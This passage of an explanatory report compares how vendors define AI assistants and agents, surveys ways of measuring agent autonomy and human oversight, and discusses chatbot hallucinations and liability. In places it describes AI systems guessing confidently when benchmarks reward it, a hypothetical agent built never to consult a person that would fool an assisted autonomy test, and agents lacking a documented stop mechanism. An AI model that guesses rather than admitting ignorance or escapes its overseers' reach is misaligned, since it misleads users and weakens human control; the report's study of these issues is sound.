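IBM's *AI agents vs. AI assistants* (Hu, Downie and Finio, last updated in February 2025) compares the two to a film star's staff. The star's assistant books restaurants and picks up the dry cleaning on request, while the agent looks for opportunities day and night without being told to. IBM describes AI assistants as "reactive", needing a prompt for every action, and AI agents as "proactive", able to break a goal into subtasks, design their own workflow and decide which tools to use.

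The comparison with a film agent makes AI agents sound more independent than Hu and colleagues' definition does. A film agent needs no instructions, but their AI agent begins with "an initial kickoff prompt". IBM's "proactive" can therefore mean only that the system keeps going after a request, whereas Microsoft's autonomous agents begin without one. Some of the examples also make the distinction between assistants and agents less clear, since banking assistants send fraud alerts that customers don't usually request individually.

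Hu and colleagues contradict themselves about tools. In their list of limitations, they write that assistants "can use tools to perform tasks", such as a spreadsheet, if developers have provided the functions. Later, they argue that assistants are reliable in most cases because "they do not use external tools". Treating the spreadsheet as an internal tool would not resolve the contradiction, because they also note that assistants connect to APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's functions. Their case for the reliability of assistants depends on the claim that assistants use no external tools. If an assistant relies on an outside service, a change to that service can break it, just as it can break an agent.

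IBM's later writing supports the view that assistants can use tools. IBM's *Agentic AI vs. generative AI* states that a generative AI system's access to other systems depends on "the tools and capabilities built around the model". A system is agentic because it plans and pursues a goal. Hu and colleagues had hinted at this when they wrote that calling tools does not by itself make a language model an agent. IBM's *What is agentic AI?* states that language models by themselves cannot use external tools while agents can, but this describes bare models and does not rule out assistants that have tools.

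This settles the question in practice, though not explicitly, because the newer comparison is with generative AI in general and IBM hasn't withdrawn the earlier claim about assistants. IBM also makes a weaker claim about independence than before. Hu and colleagues contrasted agents with assistants "which suggest actions for users to approve", but IBM now describes agentic AI as having "varying levels of autonomy" and sometimes asking for approval.

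### The expense-claim systems in each scheme

The vendors have not classified the four systems that could help with the hotel claim, so the table applies their published descriptions.

| Scheme | Chatbot | Retrieval assistant | Copilot | Agent | What mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's types | Copilot without an agent | Retrieval agent | Copilot | Autonomous agent | Whom the system serves, what it can do and what starts it |
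| Google's five levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 | Architecture and planning |
| Google Cloud's comparison | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Agent | Who makes the decisions |
| IBM's comparison | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Agent | Whether it continues without new prompts |
| AWS's levels for executives | No clear level | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Who determines the steps |
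| AWS's stages for SAP customers | Stage 1 | Stage 1 | Stage 1 | Stage 3 | What starts the work, and the number of agents |
| AWS's scoping matrix | Outside the matrix | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 4 | Permissions, approval and who starts the work |

Some placements are approximate. The copilot is not read-only, because it writes in the form, but the employee submits the claim, so Scope 2 is the nearest fit. If the copilot submitted the claim on request, Microsoft would probably class it as a task agent, because Microsoft lists submitting expense reports among the "basic tasks" of agents. AWS gives RAG pipelines with branching logic as an example of Level 2, so a retrieval assistant that always runs the same search belongs at Level 1.

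Companies differ most in how they label the retrieval assistant. In AWS's matrix, it has "no agency" because it can only read. In Google's levels, its connection to a source of information is enough to make it an agent. Microsoft uses "agent" for almost anything that combines Copilot with someone's instructions and data. IBM and Google Cloud would call it an assistant because it waits for a question.

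The expense agent is at the top of Microsoft's range and AWS's matrix because it starts by itself and changes company records, which both companies weigh heavily. It is only in the middle of Google's five levels because it is a single agent with a fixed set of tools, and Google's upper levels are for teams of agents and systems that extend themselves.

Small changes to the expense agent affect some labels and not others. If the employee must approve each claim before the agent files it, AWS's approval test moves the agent from Scope 4 to Scope 2. It is still an autonomous agent under Microsoft's definition, because the receipt triggers the work, and it stays at Level 2 under Google's. It starts to look like an assistant under Hu and colleagues' description, but it can still be agentic under IBM's newer account.

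If the agent instead files claims without approval but only when the employee asks, Microsoft would call it a task agent and AWS would lower it to Scope 3. Google's level wouldn't change, and neither would IBM's label, because IBM's definition allows an agent to begin with a prompt.

The company could also divide the work among three agents, one to read receipts, one to check the policy and one to file claims. That would move the system to Google's Level 3 and closer to the last of AWS's stages for SAP customers, even though the employee might notice no difference and the permissions and approvals could stay the same.

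Finally, a programmer could set every step in advance. IBM would no longer call the system an agent, because it wouldn't design its own workflow, and Microsoft would recommend Power Automate instead. The system would fall to Level 1 or 2 on AWS's scale for executives, but it would stay at Scope 3 or higher in the scoping matrix because it would still file claims without approval.

### Agent washing

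With so many definitions available, a vendor can usually find one under which its product counts as an agent. In June 2025, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, accused many vendors of going further by rebranding existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities", which it called "agent washing" (Gartner, 2025). Its examples were assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors of agentic AI were "real". It didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at that number, so the estimate is better evidence of Gartner's opinion than of the size of the problem.

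Others had noticed the same tendency. In LeadDev's *Why everyone’s suddenly talking about AI agents* (2024), Julia Winn, an AI product manager at the software company Intuit, predicted that most companies would market anything they could as an agent. IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent washing* (2025) reports that Gartner considers the practice "commonplace". It also quotes an analyst at IDC, a rival of Gartner, who sees a record gap between vendors' hype and customers' readiness to adopt the technology. This gap is a separate problem from mislabeling, since a company can be unready to adopt a genuine agent.

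In May 2026, Gartner (2026) was still warning about agent washing, this time in software for supply chain planning. Most of the agentic features interpreted questions, made recommendations or supported a conversation, without fundamentally changing how companies made decisions. Many products could not reorder their objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt how they carried out a plan. This list of abilities is more useful to buyers than the count of 130 vendors, because they can test for each one in a demonstration. It is also a demanding standard, since even the expense agent, which adapts its steps when a receipt is over the limit, never negotiates a trade-off.

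Vendors can reply that different buyers need different categories. Microsoft's "retrieval agent" category helps an IT department decide what to review, and Google's levels help an architect decide what to build. Microsoft's *Understanding AI agents vs. chatbots* (2025) uses only two categories for consumers. A vendor can call a search assistant an agent without deceiving anyone who looks at the description, as long as the description clearly states that the assistant only reads data.

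Gartner would probably still object to the name "retrieval agent". Gartner (2025) said in August that the most common misconception is referring to assistants as agents, and in June it had recommended assistants for simple retrieval. But Gartner's boundary isn't firm either. It wrote that "task specialization" turns assistants into agents, and a Microsoft employee who gives Copilot instructions and a set of documents is specialising it for a task. The retrieval agent doesn't qualify only because Gartner also expects agents to perform complex tasks from start to finish.

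Gartner's forecasts have a similar problem. In June 2025, it predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Either Gartner had become far more optimistic, or it defines "task-specific agent" more loosely than "agentic AI". Gartner also sells advice on choosing this software, so it benefits from a confusing market, just as vendors benefit from a broad definition.

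The vendors' reply is weakest when one company uses the same word in different senses for the same customers. Microsoft's *Agents hub* says its agents "go beyond generating responses" and take action for the user, which is untrue of a retrieval agent that only answers questions. Office Watch's *Agent vs Agents vs Actions* criticizes Microsoft for using "Agent" both for business tools that act automatically and for tools that create documents in Word and Excel. In its customer service products, where "agent" also meant a human representative, Microsoft decided to call all AI agents "autonomous agents", according to CX Today's *Microsoft Rebrands Its Contact Center Workspace*. The new name distinguishes AI agents from human ones, but no longer distinguishes autonomous AI agents from simpler ones.

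The broad definition also affects statistics. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 had grown fifteenfold in a year. An agent counts as active if someone uses it on at least one day in a 28-day period or it completes one autonomous run. The total includes agents that employees make with the simple builder and in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, so many of them may be search assistants. The growth therefore doesn't show how much more work agents are doing without people.

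AWS's *Agents vs automation a strategic guide for business leaders* suggests that buyers use a simpler test, close to Anthropic's, and ask whether the software adapts its method to a goal or follows predefined paths. This would identify a fixed workflow that had only been renamed, but a buyer would still have to ask about permissions and approval.

In March 2025, Microsoft renamed Copilot for Finance to Finance Agents. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot for Finance is now Finance Agents*, the product had gained agents that can carry out tasks for users, such as reconciling accounts. If so, the new name reflects a change in the product. But Microsoft also renamed the existing "Data Reconciliation" feature the "Financial Reconciliation agent", to reflect its "agentic capabilities". A customer could check whether that feature had changed by running the same accounts through the old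 and new versions. It has changed if the new version investigates a mismatch that the old one only listed. Gartner's charge is fair if an accountant still has to do exactly the same work as before.

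## How much autonomy products have in use

Suppose a vendor advertises its expense agent as level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only approves. The vendor could mean the highest setting the product offers, the default setting, or the way most customers run it, and these may differ. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design.

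A single setting can also span several levels, so that an agent needs approval for some actions and not for others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research platform that runs coding agents at a default level called "approve". At this level, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, treats autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which operators can adjust "per task, per tool, and per organizational policy".

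Researchers have tried to measure autonomy by studying public documents and usage records, and by inspecting or testing the agents. Documents show what a product allows, which may be quite different from what people do with it.

### Public documentation

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 products from 95 candidates and recorded 45 facts about each, as of 31 December 2025. Besides meeting the conditions on tools and oversight described earlier, a product had to be general-purpose, ready to use without programming, and prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The index excludes GitHub Copilot because it only helps with code, but includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can do many other tasks by writing code.

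Each product also had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the Index cannot show how common autonomous products are among AI products in general. Staufer and colleagues treat level 2 as equivalent to the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a system can do most tasks independently. But that middle level describes what the system can do, while level 2 describes a user who shares the planning and the work, so a product could meet either condition without the other.

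The researchers, who included Feng, relied on documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They opened accounts and looked at the interfaces where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. They sorted the products into three types and gave each type a range of levels:

| Type | Products | Usual levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 for assistants built around chat | ChatGPT Agent: 2–4 |
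| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity Comet: 4–5 |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 1–2 while someone designs an agent; often 3–5 once it is running | HubSpot Breeze: 1–3, then 5 |

Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT rank low in autonomy because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents rank high because users have few chances to intervene. Once a user sends a request to Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, the user can't easily redirect it before it finishes. ChatGPT Agent can also operate websites, but it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

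Enterprise platforms have two ranges of autonomy, one for building an agent and one for running it. An employee builds the agent by choosing its triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, sometimes with suggestions from an AI assistant. The finished agent then runs whenever an email arrives or a database changes, possibly with nobody involved. HubSpot Breeze would look like a copilot if judged only by its canvas.

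Chat products can span just as wide a range. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" in the same product at levels 3 to 5. In deep research, the system spends a while searching and writing a report before it returns to the user. They warn that users may not realise which requests will set off actions with real consequences, since they type every request into the same box. A single level for the product would be wrong for most of its uses, and users could not tell from a range of "1 to 5" what their next message will do.

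The enterprise ratings are best read as upper limits because, for platforms that let customers build agents, the researchers rated the most capable version that a customer could easily set up. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, and it reaches level 5 only when a customer sets up an agent that starts automatically and needs no approval. The Index does not record how many customers do this.

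The scale does not fit these agents well. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but nobody makes a request when a database change starts the work. The employee who built the agent can also still edit it, unlike an observer at level 5. Level 5 includes an off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents. Some enterprise platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the agent from use.

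A product may have a feature that is not documented. Researchers for the AI Agent Index found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries. They invited all 30 developers to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The largest gaps are in evidence of how agents behave, which a buyer would want. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents showed the highest levels of autonomy, but the developers of only four of them had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

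### Usage records

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed records of its own products that outsiders don't have. Complete sessions from Claude Code showed how long the agent worked and when people stepped in. Records from the public API, through which other companies build products on Anthropic's models, covered thousands of customers, but only as separate tool calls that Anthropic could not join into sessions.

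In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

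These figures describe two very different ways of using one product. The median turn suggests a copilot that returns to the user every minute, while the longest turns suggest an agent that works alone for long stretches. Duration is also a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner with no more supervision, and an agent can do something consequential, such as deleting a folder, in a second.

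#### Approvals and interruptions

At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

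Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months may also have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. The 9% interruption rate also doesn't measure whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

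Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which is typical of level 3. It also stopped to request missing passwords or access (12%) and to request approval (11%), both typical of level 4. Users can therefore be consultants and approvers within the same session.

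#### Tool calls by other companies' agents

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

"In the loop" here covers any apparent human involvement, not just prior approval. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. However, a customer's staff may review the results later in a way that Anthropic can't see. Humans had some involvement in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

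Claude also rated each call's autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This supports separating autonomy from agency, because the agents that acted most independently were often doing something harmless. Some scores are debatable, though. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored just 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

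All these figures come from one company, and its own model assigned most of the labels. The sample counts calls, not agents, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single payment. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a person can often check the result by running the code, so agents that do other work, such as filing expense claims, might get more supervision or less.

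#### Who makes the decisions

A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who made decisions rather than measuring time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to consider it finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

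A typical session therefore has a low level of autonomy for planning and a high one for execution, which resembles the separate levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed for each stage of a task. The balance varied with the user's expertise. The agent took about five actions per prompt for novices and twelve for experts in the subject. The analysis omits sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much the agent decides overall.

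Interviews and surveys can show why people supervise the same tool differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners adjust their oversight to the risk and importance of the task, their trust in the agent, and how much time they have. The effect of time pressure is worrying because a programmer with a deadline may give an agent more freedom without any better reason to trust it.

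### Tests and code inspection

Usage records exist only after a product has users, and usually only its vendor can read them, so an outside evaluator needs another way to check the vendor's claims. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

A benchmark score can't establish a product's level of autonomy. Claude Code can run the same model and earn the same score with manual or automatic approvals, although the user's role is completely different. Benchmarks normally have no user, so an agent gets no credit for asking a sensible question and may fail the task for asking it.

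#### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, which adds help until the agent reaches a success rate $T$, puts a user back into the test. The user can be a person or another AI system, and helps only when the agent asks. After a first round without help, the user gives or refuses approval and deals with similar blockers, as at level 4. Later rounds add advice, then shared work and finally direction. The user logs every intervention, and evaluators use the log to assign the level. In symbols, if $s(\ell)$ is the agent's success rate with the help typical of level $\ell$, its level is

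$$L = \max\{\ell : s(\ell) \ge T\}$$

Suppose an expense agent files 70% of claims correctly by itself, 84% when someone supplies approvals and passwords, and 93% when someone also answers its questions. If the threshold $T$ is 90%, the agent is at level 3. An agent at level 1 needs all five rounds, which is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the expected level and moving up or down.

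The test works well for an agent that knows when it needs help, but it could be badly misleading for a careless one. An agent that files every claim without asking anybody and gets 30% of them wrong would fail the first round, and further rounds would do little for it because it never requests help. It would get a low level or none, yet in use it would run entirely unsupervised. A buyer who took "level 1" to mean that the user is in charge would be mistaken. Feng and colleagues present the test as an early idea and report no results from it.

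#### Scoring from code

Anyone who read the careless agent's code would find the instruction never to consult a person. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They scored five attributes as low, middle or high in autonomy. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take and how well its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether the agents interact in a fixed order, how often the system consults a person, and how easily someone can see what it is doing.

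Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings. In AutoGen, for example, an agent scores low if "human_input_mode" is set to "always", which makes it seek input after every step, and high if it is set to "never", which means it doesn't wait for a person. An agent that is allowed to run any code it writes gets a high score for actions. Running the agent in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, lowers its score for environment.

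| Attribute | Low | Middle | High | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Order of interactions | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Visibility to people | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The first three columns of numbers count applications. A low visibility score means people can see a lot. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The three raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to find in the code.

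A product often scores high on some of the five attributes and low on others. The application GPT-Academic, for example, is in the high group for actions, environment and order of interactions, but it always consults its user. Cihon and colleagues call all five attributes aspects of autonomy, but in the terms used here, GPT-Academic has high agency and low autonomy. Averaging the five scores would hide this difference.

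Even the attribute closest to Feng and colleagues' definition is hard to score. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one component consults a person while the others work unsupervised, but the raters put Dream Team in the high group and GraphRAG in the low one. The ratings may differ because the person provides the main input in one system and only a fallback in the other. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer might depend on what the approvals are for.

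Code inspection takes little effort and is safe because nobody has to run the agent. It also found that most of the applications kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which shows how much defaults matter. But it can't show whether the person who must approve every step reads the requests, so Feng and colleagues accept it only as a preliminary check. Together, the two methods could identify an agent whose results show that it should ask for human input but whose code never lets it.

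### Whether people grant less autonomy than models can handle

Anthropic concluded from its usage records that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "significant deployment overhang." The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. All three companies earn more when customers delegate more, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

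In one argument, Anthropic notes that the longest turns grew steadily longer instead of jumping in length with each new model. If capability alone determined autonomy, it reasons, the length would have jumped, so people must have been catching up with what models could already do. But people also take time to adopt a new model and learn what it is good for, which could smooth out a rise caused by better models.

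Anthropic also compared its records with an evaluation by METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these numbers measure different things. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same task much faster. It also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, in a setting where failure has no consequences.

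More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the models and the product also improved during those months, so the staff may have had less to correct. To show an overhang, researchers would need to compare the same model's results on similar tasks with more and less supervision.

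People may also have been cautious because Claude often failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in data from November 2025, Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of API tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Given these rates, it may have been sensible to supervise long tasks closely.

#### What has changed since

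Models have become much more capable since the February study. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If people had kept working as they did in early 2026, any overhang would have grown greatly.

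But users now delegate more as well. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person over eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from a 0.1% sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The size of a request doesn't show how closely the user followed the work.

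During one week in June, about 64% of individual Codex users and 67% of business users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's employees. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, while the top 1% had at least 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents in parallel. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of turns in Codex used an external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. The other 40% or so of Codex turns may have been ordinary conversation, even though Codex is sold as an agent.

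Claude Code's users loosened their controls too. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default on several subscription plans. A rating of Claude Code based on its default settings in July would then have needed revising, though little had changed for people who already skipped the requests.

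Spending data are better evidence that AI agents don't run continuously than that they lack autonomy. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) looked at when businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's activity. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. But as a reader commented, an agent that answers customers without any supervision would also be busiest on weekdays, because that is when customers write. The expense agent would likewise be idle on most Sundays if few hotels sent receipts then.

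*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises the company's October study of its own workforce, where delegation has gone furthest. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour of human work, yet interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for somebody to answer. The agents were limited by people's attention rather than by distrust. They could have done more, but waiting for a decision that only the user can make is not an overhang, because the agent is not being held back unnecessarily.

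Whether an overhang exists also depends on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Close supervision is therefore probably excessive for the training-run checks, but the coding needs some supervision. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that begin without permission requests may include both well-judged delegation and recklessness. Anthropic's claim is most convincing for software that people can test and easily undo. The published figures do not show whether people are too cautious or not cautious enough with expense claims, payments or medical records.

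## Risks of systems that answer and suggest

Chatbots, retrieval assistants and copilots cannot pay a bill or delete a record by themselves, so most of the harm they do occurs when a person believes their output, repeats it or accepts it into their own work. If a chatbot invents a hotel limit of €200, the harm occurs when an employee relies on it to book a €180 room.

### False answers from chatbots

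A language model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some of these errors begin in pre-training. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, so models rarely get it wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has seen someone's birthday once or never has learnt that a date belongs in the sentence, but has little basis for choosing one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. In simplified form,

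$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and $\varepsilon$ is small when there are many examples and many possible wrong answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many more the model has never seen. The limit applies to a model fresh from pre-training, before developers have taught it when to decline.

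Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and an honest refusal earns nothing, so developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

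$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess with a 60% chance of success loses 0.6 points on average.

Human raters add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and post-training rewards what raters prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic theory that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Even so, a model may still be able to recognise many of the questions it can't answer. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

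#### How often models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation firm, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

$$H = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct, so it excludes them. People often misread the rate as the share of all answers that are false.

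In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how often each model is wrong overall:

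| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | About 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best net score, but it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon gets far fewer questions right but is wrong only about once in fifty. A user who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while one who acts on answers immediately might be safer with Argon.

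Settings also affect the rate, which falls from 11% to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Differences this large between models with similar abilities suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and configure them, which supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of the questions. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Because the remaining questions are hard, a chatbot will make fewer mistakes in ordinary use than the table implies.

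#### Who answers for a false statement

A company may have to compensate a customer who acts on its chatbot's false answer, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but linked to a page on the same site that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630, applied within a week and got no refund.

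Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

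The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care and the customer reasonably relied on the answer. A company could therefore escape liability for an answer that no sensible person would believe. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it isn't clear that the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada never described its chatbot, and the conversation took place nineteen days before ChatGPT was released. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply whether or not the chatbot used a language model.

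### Wrong answers from good sources

A retrieval assistant adds a source, but its answer can still be wrong. The search may return the wrong passage, such as the hotel limit for another country. It may also return a policy that the company replaced last year, since an old document can match the question as well as the current one. Or the model may misread the passage. For example, if a policy requires a written reason for anything above €150, the assistant may tell the employee that the company never pays more than €150.

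Links to sources help catch some of these errors more than others. An employee who opens the policy will notice that the assistant misread it. The outdated document is harder to catch because its text matches the assistant's answer.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, measured such errors in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They put just over 200 legal questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. One tool described a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

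The models behind those tools are long out of date, and later results are more encouraging. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a retrieval tool, with a reasoning model from OpenAI, or without AI. The students with the retrieval tool submitted about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while the reasoning model introduced some. The trial measured the work after students had a chance to correct it, so it doesn't show that the tool itself made fewer errors. Legal benchmarks have also become stricter. In one that Artificial Analysis runs, work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

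Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

#### The Munich ruling

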